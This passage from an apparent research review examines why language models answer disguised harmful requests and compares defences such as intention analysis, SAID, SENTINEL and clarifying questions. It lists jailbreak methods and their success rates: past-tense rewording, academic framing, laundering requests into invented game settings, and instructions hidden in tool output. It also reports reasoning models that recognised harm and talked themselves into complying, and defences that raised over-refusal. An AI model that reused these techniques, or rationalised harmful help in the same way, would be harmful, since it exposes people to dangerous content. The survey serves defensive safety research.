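| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% |

The future tense is a useful control because a question about the future has no historical reading. It still raised GPT-4o's rate from 1% to 61%, so a historical reading can account for at most the further 27 points that the past tense added. The rest of the increase may come from turning an instruction into a question, or just from making 20 attempts with an unfamiliar wording. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the future tense had little effect and the past tense added 48 points, so an assumed historical purpose could explain more of the increase.

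Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the main cause is that refusal training contains too few harmful questions about the past. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data in which 5% of the examples were refusals of such questions, the jailbreak's success rate fell from 74% to 0%. The model's refusal rate for harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 22%. This result is consistent with a gap in training, but it does not rule out commitment, since the new examples could also have taught the model to consider whether a request has a harmful purpose.

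Results from the reasoning models are better evidence against commitment. In successful attacks on the o1 models, the summary of the model's reasoning included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was about history. The model had therefore detected the harm before it answered, as both unheeded harm and weighing predict.

*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes reasoning models that help with harmful requests without any jailbreak. In one example, a model recognises that a request about stealing credit card details is a problem, then assumes that the user is working on security and helps. The model settles on a harmless purpose only after it has recognised the harm, which reverses the order in premise 2.

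No published study appears to have repeated the full past-tense experiment on the text models of late 2026. The closest successor, *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026), covers image generators and reports success rates of 83% for Google's Nano Banana Pro, 67% for GPT-Image-2 and 100% for the older open model SD-XL. Questions about the future again succeeded less often than questions about the past.

These rates come from an attack that adapts over several turns, so they do not measure the effect of changing the tense alone. They also conflict with a breakdown in the same paper, where SD-XL's rate is 65.9%, and the three-model average is 33.8% without adaptation and 62.3% with it.

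Other evidence suggests that fixed rewordings have become less effective against text models. *JailMeter* (2026) re-scored 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found lower success rates on newer models, especially when compared within a model family. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), a group of fixed disguises almost never worked against either model, while attacks that adapted to the model's replies did better.

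### Professional settings

A pharmacologist and a poisoner can ask the same question about a toxin for different reasons, and a model that refuses every technical question fails the pharmacologist. In *Into the Gray Zone*, Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how a professional setting changes models' answers to harmful requests. They discussed the abstract of a research paper with each of three models, then made a request on one of eight harmful topics.

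A paper from one field made the models more compliant mostly on that field's dangers, while a paper about jailbreaks made them more compliant on all eight topics. A committed model could behave this way if the paper led it to assume that the user was a researcher in the field. A model that weighs possibilities could too, because the paper makes a legitimate purpose more likely.

Hung and colleagues built an automated attack around safety research. It succeeded on 93 of 100 harmful requests to GPT-5.2 and on all 100 for each of six other models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

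Their measurements inside Qwen3-8B fit weighing or unheeded harm better than commitment. The attack requests produced internal states between those for harmless and openly harmful requests. If the model had settled on a harmless purpose, the most successful attacks should have produced states closest to those for harmless requests. Instead, the attacks that drew the most harmful answers produced states closer to those for requests the model refused.

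Another possible reason for this pattern is that some attacks diluted the harmful goal so much that the request and its answer both became harmless. The evidence comes from a two-dimensional projection of one layer of a small model, and such projections can distort distances.

The near-perfect success rates depend partly on the number of messages sent. The attack can send up to 96 messages for each harmful request, and it keeps the most harmful answer from each batch of eight. With one message instead of eight at each attempt, success fell from 93% to 54% on GPT-5.2 and from 100% to 79% on Llama 4 Scout, but stayed at 100% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hung and colleagues also warn that their scoring extracts claims from the conversation, which can make the claims look more harmful than they were in context.

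A jailbreak does not always take many rounds. In *ADVERSA* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave a harmful answer in the first round when the request had an academic setting. However, the experiment had only five conversations per model, and the attacking model sometimes refused to attack. As a result, Gemini received three fewer attack messages, which may have made it look safer.

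### Requests without alarming words

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) removed a different kind of information, using GPT-5.1 to replace alarming words in harmful requests with neutral ones and to move real people and institutions into an invented setting, such as a game. The requests kept their details, so someone could apply the answers to the real world with small changes.

They tested ten models on AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard sets of harmful requests. On AdvBench, the average jailbreak success rate was 3.86% for the original requests and 87.54% after a single rewrite. The HarmBench average was 10.55% before the rewrite and 79.10% after it. On AdvBench, the rate rose from 1.93% to 82.61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 2.42% to 79.71% for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

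Commitment is a more plausible explanation here than for the other attacks. The models refused nearly all the original requests, so they would probably have refused the rewritten ones if they had understood them as requests about the real world. The invented setting also has an obvious harmless reading, which is that the user is designing a game.

Golchin and Wetter offer the simpler explanation that refusals depend largely on alarming words. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because each rewrite changes both the words and the setting. Changing one at a time could separate them. Models may also recognize harm late. In Chua and colleagues' experiments, Llama showed little harm signal for reworded requests until it began to answer.

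### Which account fits each result

| What the prompt leaves open | Study | Models | Baseline | Success rate | Account best supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assumption behind a remark | Chen and colleagues | Four models from 2026 | 23.3%, direct prompt | 77.7% or 66.8% | Unheeded harm or weighing |
| The end of the sentence | Kim and colleagues | Open Gemma, Llama and Qwen models | 26.4%, complete question | 38.4% | Late recognition or unheeded harm |
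| Whether the interest is historical | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | GPT-4o | 1%, direct request | 57% in one attempt, 88% in 20 | Unclear for GPT-4o; unheeded harm or weighing for o1 |
| Whether the asker is a professional | Hung and colleagues | Seven models, including GPT-5.2 | No direct request; best rival attack 69.9% | 99.0% | Weighing or unheeded harm |
| Whether the target is real | Golchin and Wetter | Ten models, including Gemini 3 Pro | 3.86%, original request | 87.54% | Commitment or late recognition |

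The success rates in the table cannot be used to rank the attacks, because the studies used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts. Counting attempts differently can even reverse a ranking. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, the Adaptive attack succeeded on 46.24% of single attempts and the DSN attack on 47.33%. When every allowed attempt was counted, Adaptive's rate was 59.17% and DSN's was 54.83%. This change in counting also raised Adaptive's rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from 11.93% to 44%.

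Repetition can also show whether an attack works evenly. If every past-tense question had a 57% chance of succeeding against GPT-4o, 20 independent attempts would succeed on practically all of them:

$$1 - 0.43^{20} > 0.9999$$

The actual figure was 88%, so the attack must have worked easily on some requests and hardly at all on others. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it weaker for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, where alarming words tend to remain after the rewrite. It was also weaker for very specific tasks, such as writing a poem that glorifies a particular event, perhaps because a historical question is a poor substitute for such a task.

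The choice of judge matters about as much. For the past-tense attack on GPT-4o, the measured success rate was 88% with GPT-4 as the judge, 73% with a set of simple rules and 65% with Llama-3 70B. For o1-preview, it was 78% with GPT-4 and 50% with Llama-3 70B. Andriushchenko and Flammarion add that many of the o1 answers counted as successes would be of limited use to an attacker. Some, for example, gave general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself.

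Multi-turn prompts introduce another confound, because earlier messages may make a model more willing to supply what the prompt leaves out. In *Automating Deception* (2025), keeping the conversation history raised the success rate of multi-turn attacks by an average of 12.1 percentage points on GPT-4o and 1 point on Claude 3 Haiku, and made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Extra turns alone probably do not explain Chen and colleagues' result, since the two other multi-turn attacks they tried had average success rates of 23.3% and 17.6%, no better than a direct prompt.

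### Harmless answers that are not refusals

A low success rate can also be misleading, because a model that misunderstands a harmful request may give a harmless answer without judging whether the request is harmful. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, found this problem when they translated harmful requests. Even when a translation leaves nothing out, a model with a weak grasp of Igbo may miss much of the request.

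The experiment used 296 harmful tasks, each with the address of a web page that would help with it. Ten models decided whether to fetch the page, then wrote an answer. They fetched it for 46.9% of the English requests and 67.4% of the translated ones.

The four smallest models gave fewer harmful answers in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole than in English because they were less able to help, not because they refused more often. The share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across the other four languages, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0% and refusals stayed at about 25% of all answers.

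Nawal and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the goal of each request in English. The small models identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in each of the four other languages. When the researchers excluded requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the rate of harmful answers stayed roughly level for requests the models understood (67.9% in English and 71.0% in the other languages) but fell from 63.8% to 53.7% for requests they did not understand.

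Four commercial models showed the opposite pattern. Their rate of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 60.7% in the same four languages, and most of the rest were refusals. A language model sorted the harmless answers into refusals and failures, and nobody checked its labels by hand, so the exact share of each is uncertain.

The same error can affect comparisons between models of different sizes. *JailMeter* found that small models sometimes resist complicated jailbreaks only because they lose track of the instructions and answer something else. If such a model misreads an ambiguous request and gives a useless reply, a judge that looks only for harmful content will score the reply as safe. A test of the commitment hypothesis therefore has to count misunderstandings separately from refusals.

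## Pipelines that infer the intent and then judge it

If models answer unsafely because they misread requests, making them work out what the user wants before they answer should help. In an interpret-then-evaluate pipeline, a model first states the user's goal in plain words. The same model or another one then judges that statement, and the system answers or refuses accordingly.

### Stating the intent before answering

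An early version, intention analysis, needs no training. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) described it in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*. The model receives two prompts. In response to the first, it must identify the intention behind the request, with a focus on safety, ethics and legality, without answering the request yet, and must begin its reply with "The essential intention of the query is". In response to the second, it must keep that intention in mind and answer the original request within its safety rules.

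Zhang and colleagues assume that jailbreaks work because an elaborate disguise distracts the model from the harmful question inside it. This assumption is close to the commitment hypothesis. Intention analysis reduced the average attack success rate across eight models from 50.6% to 2.4%. The table compares intention analysis with two simpler defences for five of these models.

| Model | No defence | Asking the model if the request is harmful | Safety reminder | Intention analysis |
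|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 72.5% | 34.0% | 21.9% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0% | 48.6% | 48.0% | 2.9% |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1% | 42.8% | 49.8% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 60.0% | 8.1% | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The safety reminder is the more useful comparison because both prompts in intention analysis also remind the model to be safe. Stating the intention seems to add more than 40 percentage points of protection for the two Vicuna models, but for DeepSeek-67B a reminder alone works nearly as well as intention analysis. Zhang and colleagues also report that the defence still works despite some errors in the stated intention, so part of its effect must come from something other than a correct interpretation.

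Intention analysis made each answer 18% to 70% slower, depending on the model. It also made some models less helpful. On a standard test of ordinary requests, Llama-3-8B's win rate against a reference model fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, although Vicuna-13B's rose slightly.

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to state the intent instead of prompting them to. For each of 100 jailbreak prompts, they gave a larger model the harmful request behind it and had the model write out how to deduce that request from the prompt, followed by a safe reply. For the open models, they added 500 ordinary requests with stated intents and normal answers. They tested this method, Intent-FT, against two attacks that keep revising a prompt until it works. PAIR has another model rewrite the whole request, while the adaptive attack changes only a string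 at the end.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | PAIR | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Adaptive | 90% | 17% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | PAIR | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Adaptive | 99% | 92% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | PAIR | 98% | 60% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Adaptive | 63% | 48% | 0% |

These rates count only answers that the judge gave the maximum harm score of 10. Against PAIR, GPT-4.1-mini's average score with Intent-FT was still 6.5, so some of its answers that scored below 10 were probably harmful too.

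Stating an intent does not by itself protect a model. When Yeo and colleagues trained Llama only on the ordinary requests, it learned to state intents but still gave many harmful answers. Training on plain harmful requests with refusals did not help against PAIR either. The main comparison lacks a model trained on the same jailbreak prompts with refusals but no stated intents. In a separate experiment that comes closer to this, an untuned Llama model trained with stated intents was safer and refused fewer harmless requests than one trained without them.

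Yeo and colleagues also gave the original models intents written by the trained models, along with jailbreak prompts that had previously worked. GPT-4.1-mini then refused almost every time, and Llama failed substantially less often. Both models would apparently have refused if they had recognised the harmful goal themselves, as the commitment hypothesis requires. The intents helped Qwen much less. It often answered even when the harmful goal was stated explicitly, which is closer to unheeded harm.

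On 250 harmless requests from XSTest, Intent-FT made Llama and GPT-4.1-mini refuse less often than they did without any defence, while intention analysis made them refuse more often. For the request "How can I smash my exam next week", the Intent-FT model correctly interpreted "smash" as doing well. Other defences led the model to refuse or to assume the user wanted to cheat.

### Judging the intent separately

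With intention analysis and Intent-FT, the model writes the intent and the answer in one conversation, so a persuasive jailbreak prompt can still affect the answer. *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates these steps. The model first summarises the request in a sentence, following instructions that do not mention safety. The system then adds a short prefix such as "Can I" to the summary, sends the result to the model as a new request, and checks the reply for phrases like "I'm sorry". If the model refuses, the system rejects the original request; otherwise, the model answers it as usual.

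For prompts longer than 500 tokens, the system summarises each segment separately and rejects the whole prompt if the model refuses any of the summaries. This guards against an attacker who spreads a harmful goal across a long story. The system produces only one reading of a short request, because the instructions ask for one sentence about the user's "core goal".

Across six kinds of jailbreak, SAID lowered the average harm score, on a scale from 1 to 5, from 4.34 to 1.05 in Vicuna-7B and from 4.16 to 1.27 in Guanaco, another open model. SAID increased the time per token by 4% to 34%, while intention analysis more than doubled it in three of the four models tested and nearly doubled it in the fourth. With Llama 2, intention analysis was slightly safer than SAID, but its answers to ordinary requests scored 2.41 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.00 for SAID and 4.06 with no defence.

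Another option is to have a different model judge the intent. In *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared their method with such an analyser. The analyser reads the whole conversation, infers the user's underlying intent, and labels it malicious or benign with a reason. It does this several times and takes a vote. If neither label leads by at least two votes, it assesses the request again along with the competing reasons.

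Averaged over two strong attacks and four sets of harmful requests, the analyser reduced attack success on GPT-4.1-mini from 89% to 61%. Voting helps only when the votes make different mistakes. Suppose that each vote misses a harmful intent 30% of the time. If the errors are independent, a simple majority of three votes misses it in

$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 = 21.6\%$$

of cases. But if a well-disguised prompt fools every vote in the same way, the rate stays at 30%. Votes from one model reading one prompt probably share many of their errors.

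### Matching the request with the answer

In *Reactivating Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) infer intent from the request and the answer together. Their system, SENTINEL, relies on the idea that an attacker can hide the goal of a jailbreak in a poem or a role-play, but a successful answer still has to contain what the attacker wants. The parts of the prompt that resemble the answer should therefore reveal the real request.

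SENTINEL divides the request and the unfinished answer into short overlapping stretches of text and gives each stretch a weight. It chooses the request's weights, *p*, and the answer's weights, *q*, to minimise

$$p^{\top}D_{xy}\,q \;-\; \alpha\left(p^{\top}D_{xx}\,p + q^{\top}D_{yy}\,q\right)$$

Each *D* is a table of distances in meaning: $D_{xy}$ between stretches of the request and stretches of the answer, $D_{xx}$ within the request, and $D_{yy}$ within the answer. The first term is small when the heavily weighted stretches of the request and answer mean similar things. The part in brackets favors variety, which keeps the weight from all falling on a single pair of phrases. SENTINEL then keeps the words with high weights and measures how far the model's state for them lies along the refusal direction. If this score is unusually high, SENTINEL stops the answer and refuses. It repeats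 this check every ten tokens, up to ten times.

Across seven kinds of attack, SENTINEL reduced the average success rate from 69.5% to 2.9% for Mistral-7B and from 18.4% to 1.9% for Llama-3-8B. Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate that it adds less than 10% to the time needed to write an answer. However, refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 2% to 25% for Mistral-7B and from 7% to 30% for Llama-3-8B. Refusals of everyday requests stayed at about 3% or below.

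| Design | Attack success, before and after | Effect on harmless requests | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention analysis | 50.6% to 2.4% (eight models) | More refusals on XSTest in a later test | 18–70% more time per answer |
| Intent-FT | 95% to 27% (PAIR, three models) | Fewer refusals on XSTest for two of three models | Training, and an intent before each answer |
| SAID | Harm score 3.3 to 1.1 out of 5 (four models) | Slightly lower answer quality | 4–34% more time per token |
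| Separate analyser | 89% to 61% (GPT-4.1-mini) | Not reported | Several extra model calls |
| SENTINEL | 41.2% to 2.9% (four models) | Refusals of borderline requests up from 8% to 27% | Under 10% more time |

Attack success rates depend heavily on how strong the attack is. With intention analysis on Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR succeeded 5% of the time in Chen, Wang and colleagues' experiment but 32% of the time in Yeo and colleagues'. Most of the gap is probably due to Yeo and colleagues using a stronger attacking model, making up to 45 attempts per request, and counting the attack as successful if any attempt worked.

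### When the prompt misleads the intent step

A model asked to state the intent of a jailbreak prompt may follow the prompt's instructions instead of analysing them. In an example from Chen, Wang and colleagues, the prompt tells the model to disregard earlier instructions and write a post against masks and vaccines. During the first step of intention analysis, the model correctly stated that the user wanted such a post, and then wrote it. It refused only at the second step. A developer could hide the first reply from the user, but the example shows that a model can state a harmful goal accurately and pursue it in the same reply.

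Intention analysis failed most often on long role-play prompts. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the two-step version let through 12% of AutoDAN attacks and 13% of GPTFuzz attacks, both of which wrap the request in elaborate instructions. When Chen, Wang and colleagues combined the two steps into one prompt, the rates rose to 22% and 24%. SENTINEL let through less than 1% of each type of attack.

Yeo and colleagues saw two kinds of failure. Often the intent the model stated left out the hidden harm, as the commitment hypothesis predicts. In another example, a model they had fine-tuned to be harmful identified the harm and answered anyway. Better interpretation would help only with the first kind.

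### How errors add up over two stages

Suppose the first stage of a pipeline misses the harmful meaning in 10% of harmful requests, and the second stage fails to recognise harm in 5% of the harmful intents it receives. The pipeline blocks a harmful request only if both stages work, so the share that gets through is

$$1 - 0.90 \times 0.95 = 14.5\%$$

Even a perfect judge would leave the rate at 10%, because it cannot object to a meaning that the first stage left out.

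The central weakness of passing on a single intent is that the pipeline settles on one reading of the request and judges only that. This makes premises 1 and 3 of the commitment hypothesis true by design. If the first stage summarises "Where should I stand to shoot the parade?" as "The user wants a good place to photograph the parade", a judge that sees only the summary will approve it. SAID partly avoids the problem by giving the original request back to the model, which can still refuse, but the summary adds nothing if the model would have refused the original request anyway.

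Intent-FT may strengthen the model's commitment to one reading of a request by having it state that reading before it answers. SENTINEL has a similar problem, because it assumes that the answer reflects what the user really wants. When the request is ambiguous, the answer may reflect only the reading the model chose. For example, if the model writes about camera angles, the parts of the request that match its answer will also look harmless.

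The obvious remedy is to extract several readings and refuse if any is harmful, but this multiplies the false alarms. If a harmless request has five harmless readings and each has a 3% chance of triggering a refusal, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.97^5 = 14.1\%$$

This assumes that the errors are independent. If the same readings always triggered false alarms together, the rate would stay at 3%.

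Suppose that listing five readings reduces the first stage's miss rate from 10% to 2%. The share of harmful requests that get through then falls from 14.5% to 6.9%. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, the pipeline blocks about 8 more of them with the longer list but also refuses about 1,100 more harmless ones, or roughly 145 for each additional harmful request blocked. By the earlier calculation, the longer list is worth using only if answering a harmful request does at least 145 times as much harm as answering a harmless one does good.

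Refusing whenever any reading is harmful works even worse when a request is truly ambiguous. The gun reading of the parade request is harmful, so a pipeline with this rule would refuse every photographer, however rare gunmen are. The rule treats a small probability of harm as 1, while passing on only the most likely reading treats it as 0. To weigh the readings, a pipeline would need its first stage to pass on how likely each one is, which none of these designs does.

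### Reasoning that leads back to an answer

Reasoning models could interpret and evaluate a request in their written thinking, without a separate pipeline. To study how this goes wrong, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests. One model then judged whether each answer was harmful, and another judged whether the reasoning had identified the risk.

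In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases, the model identified the harm but answered anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%. Mao and colleagues sorted these cases by how the model justified answering.

| Model | Recast the request as harmless | Answered with a warning | Faulty logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40.9% | 57.0% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 39.2% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 57.9% | 5.2% |
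| Qwen3-14B | 38.6% | 58.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.9% | 59.0% | 4.2% |

When the figures for DeepSeek-R1 are combined, about 53% of its unsafe answers came with a warning, and about 38% came after the model reinterpreted the request as harmless, for example by reasoning that "the user could be a student". The model failed to identify the risk in only about 6%. If the written reasoning is a fair guide to what the model registered, commitment before any harm judgment could explain at most that 6%. As in *Self-Jailbreaking*, the harmless reinterpretations came too late to count as commitment.

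*Chain of Risk* (2026) describes a failure that fits commitment better. In one example, the prompt is a request for content for a fictional game. The model's reasoning looks fairly harmless, but its final answer contains usable harmful recipes. The model may have interpreted the request as fiction without checking whether the recipes would also work outside the game.

Longer reasoning could therefore make models less safe by giving them more room to find an excuse to comply. *The Cost of Thinking* (Yang, 2026) compared nine models or model pairs with and without a thinking mode under four kinds of jailbreak. Thinking usually raised the attack success rate. For Qwen3-8B on AdvBench, for example, AutoDAN's rate rose from 22.9% to 40.2%. In one exception, thinking reduced the success rate of attacks that supply a harmful example from 75.6% to 55.2% for Qwen3-1.7B. The largest increases are hard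 to interpret because they come from comparing DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models with ordinary models that had different safety training.

Yang reports that about 80% of harmful responses contained wording associated with refusal, and concludes that the models mostly recognized the questions as harmful. But that wording includes "never", "is not" and "cannot", which appear in all kinds of text. About a third of the harmful responses mentioned educational purposes, which is more specific evidence of a justification for answering. Harmful responses also followed longer reasoning, but refusing requires little reasoning, so the length may result from the decision to answer rather than cause it.

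*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) cites a 2025 study whose findings are consistent with Mao and colleagues' analysis. In that study, many poorly aligned reasoning models correctly identified harmful prompts. Their internal tendency to refuse stayed high through most of the thinking, then dropped sharply just before the answer.

### When reasoning helps

The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than whether it reasons. Yang started the model's thinking with a sentence saying that it would first check whether the request was safe and refuse if it was not. The AutoDAN attack's success rate fell from 40.2% to 0% on Qwen3-8B and from 70.8% to 0% on DeepSeek's commercial reasoning model. The Qwen3 models had almost never written explicit safety checks before, but with the added sentence these checks appeared in 69% of their reasoning. Yang did not test harmless requests,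 so some of the improvement may come from the models refusing more requests of every kind.

Mao and colleagues found the step in a model's reasoning that justified answering, rewrote it, and trained the model on the corrected version. For Qwen3-32B, the average attack success rate across five tests fell from 39.8% to 6.1%, while its scores on maths and coding tests hardly changed. The models already detected most of the harm, so the training mainly had to stop them from answering anyway.

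Training on safe reasoning does not always work so well. The SafeChain training set reduced attack success on WildJailbreak from 64.4% to 48.0% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In Mao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B still had an average attack success rate of about 42% after SafeChain training. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) has the model decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason, and reports larger safety gains than SafeChain's. Deciding first prevents the model from reasoning its way out of a refusal, but the model must then decide before it has worked out what an unclear request means.

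*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful goals into fragments and scattered them through long texts. After either of two kinds of safety training, a small reasoning model refused every harmful goal it could find stated in one place. It refused less reliably when it had to piece the goal together. The training also raised its refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests from 1.6% to 41.2% with one method and 36.4% with the other.

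For agents, the effect of reasoning depends on where the harmful instruction comes from. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), reasoning reduced the success rate of malicious user instructions against Kimi-K2 by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the task. But it made every model more vulnerable to harmful instructions hidden in code or tool output. The agents treated those sources as trustworthy, and their reasoning justified following the instructions.

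*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) found that most of the frontier models it tested were safe, but that their reasoning rarely explored unsafe possibilities. It compares this reasoning to a "rubber-stamp". A model that reasons this way will refuse an obviously dangerous request, but it may not consider other meanings of a word like "shoot".

### Disguised requests and ambiguous requests

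The attack success rates in these studies measure disguised harmful requests, not ambiguous ones. Researchers start with an openly harmful request and use an attack to hide it in a story, a role-play or a string of odd characters. The first stage succeeds if it recovers the original harmful goal. It can't recover a goal from the parade request, because the photographer and the gunman type the same words.

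The harmless requests come closer to ambiguity. The word "smash" in "Smash my exam" can have a violent sense, but the rest of the sentence largely makes the intended sense clear, and the correct response to these requests is always to answer. None of the tests includes a request that could plausibly be read as either harmless or harmful, so we can't tell from them how a pipeline would handle one.

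The difference also affects how to interpret Mao and colleagues' results. They count it as a failure when a model reasons that someone asking about a bomb "could be a student", because the test prompt was harmful. But when a request is truly ambiguous, a good interpreter should consider that the user might be harmless. Training a model never to consider this could make it safer against jailbreaks but worse at understanding ordinary people.

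Uppaal and colleagues' sets of benign, dual-use and malicious prompts would provide a direct test. A researcher could run each pipeline on all three versions of a task and record both the stated intent and the final answer. If the stated intent for the dual-use version includes only the benign purpose, and the judge approves it, the pipeline has committed to the benign reading. If the stated intent includes both purposes, any unsafe answer must result from a failure by the judge or the model that writes the answer.

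## Listing readings, asking the user and judging the answer

A pipeline that passes on one inferred intent fails whenever that inference is wrong. To avoid depending on a single inference, the model can answer several readings separately, ask the user which one they meant, or give only an answer that would be safe under any of them.

### Listing the readings

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to answer ambiguous requests by listing up to five readings, each with its answer. One of their requests is to search a film database for horror films and thrillers with a $20 million budget. The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the model should write a separate database query for each reading.

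They used reinforcement learning with two rewards, recall for ambiguous requests and precision for clear ones:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct answers given}}{\text{all correct answers}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct answers given}}{\text{all answers given}}$$

The model's reward is 1/2 if it writes only one of the two film queries and 1 if it writes both. Adding a wrong third query to those two does not lower the reward. For a clear request, the correct answer alone gets a reward of 1, but adding two answers to spurious readings lowers it to 1/3. The training data only has to contain the correct answers, because the model works out the readings itself.

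The table shows how often each method found every correct answer to an ambiguous question. The last test used databases from a collection the trained models had not seen.

| Test | Prompting, 4B model | Prompting, 235B model | Ordinary fine-tuning, 4B | Recall and precision rewards, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 45.5% | 45.5% | 20.3% | 61.0% |
| Database questions | 3.8% | 18.3% | 58.8% | 74.1% |
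| Database questions, unseen collection | 9.3% | 38.2% | 9.1% | 49.1% |

Sampling many replies from a model did not recover the missing readings either. Its answers apparently tend to follow the same reading each time, even if other readings remain active in its internal states.

The trained model also lists readings that nobody intended. On clear questions about a passage, only 40.7% of its answers matched the correct one. Saparina and Lapata argue that listing extra readings is better than silently choosing one when safety is at stake, but they tested no harmful requests.

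The reward would have to change for requests with a harmful reading, because a model currently gets full recall only if it answers every reading. A safer reward would give credit for naming the harmful reading and declining it. Asked "The dog bit my neighbour. How do I have him put down?", the model could explain how to approach a vet and add that it won't help kill the neighbour. The training data would need labels for harmful readings.

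Even this change would not help with the parade request. Saparina and Lapata define a question as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different answers, and the parade request may not qualify, because a photographer and a gunman could use the same list of rooftops. The model could refuse to list rooftops for a shooting and still give the gunman the same list by treating the request as one about photography. The request about the lock has the same problem.

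A safety check would have to cover the answers as well as the readings. Human annotators found that about 90% of the readings fitted their answers, but the model sometimes stated a correct reading and then wrote a query that did not follow it.

### When a question is worth asking

People switch between listing and asking depending on how many options there are. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, had 125 people imagine situations such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks the bar has. When participants could not tell what the customer would like, they tended to list every drink if there were few and to ask if there were many. In a second experiment, people were more likely to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door.

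Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built an agent that calculates whether to ask the user a question. For each possible question, the agent simulates the replies and finds the best action after each one. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden on the user. This rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and shopping.

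The same rule applies to the earlier example, where *p* is the probability that the request is harmful, answering is worth 1 − 11*p* and refusing is worth 0. If everyone replies honestly, asking is worth 1 − *p* before subtracting 0.1 for the delay. The value of the question, before that cost, is therefore

$$(1-p) - \max(0,\ 1-11p) = \min(10p,\ 1-p)$$

The value peaks at 0.91 when *p* is 1/11, the threshold for answering. At that threshold, answering and refusing are equally good on the available evidence, so the reply makes the most difference.

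Suppose that a share *λ* of harmful askers lie about their purpose, while the rest admit it or give up. Asking is then worthwhile only if *λ* is low enough, and the limit is lower for more suspicious requests. At the threshold, the value of asking falls to 0.91(1 − *λ*), which still exceeds the 0.1 penalty for asking unless more than 89% lie. At *p* = 30%, where the model would otherwise refuse, the value is 0.7 − 3*λ*, so asking is worthwhile only if fewer than 20% lie.

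However, a stated purpose can also narrow the help that the user needs. Someone who claims to be photographing the parade could get advice about light, lenses and the press area instead of a list of rooftops. Suppose this narrower answer is worth 0.8 to an honest asker and costs 2 when the asker is lying. If every harmful asker lies, asking is worth

$$0.8(1-p) - 2p - 0.1 = 0.7 - 2.8p$$

At *p* = 10%, the value of asking is 0.42, compared with 0.35 for the partial answer considered earlier, 0 for refusing and −0.1 for a full answer. Asking can therefore be worthwhile even if it never exposes a liar, because the reply helps the model choose which partial answer to give.

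### Tests of clarification on risky requests

Models rarely ask for clarification on their own, as Su and Cardie found with trivia questions. Instructions can make them ask somewhat more often. When Gupta and Tanwisuth used system prompts that told models to clarify unclear requests, 47.4% of replies asked for clarification, compared with 32.3% under their other prompts. Most of their test items concerned instructions from different sources rather than harm.

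The clarifying prompts did not make refusals better at separating unsafe requests from safe ones. The average *d′* was 2.28, compared with 2.46 for prompts that told the model to answer directly. But Gupta and Tanwisuth scored only the first reply, and the benefit of a clarifying question comes after the user responds.

In *When Reasoning Is Not Enough*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whole conversations with models that process both images and text. In one example, a user shows the model a picture of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and tells it to follow the instructions on the labels. The user might mean one product or both, and mixing them releases chlorine gas. A model that could not ask for clarification assumed the user meant both and explained how to combine them.

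Their system, SAFE-PRO, calculates a score at each step of its reasoning and asks a question if the score is high enough:

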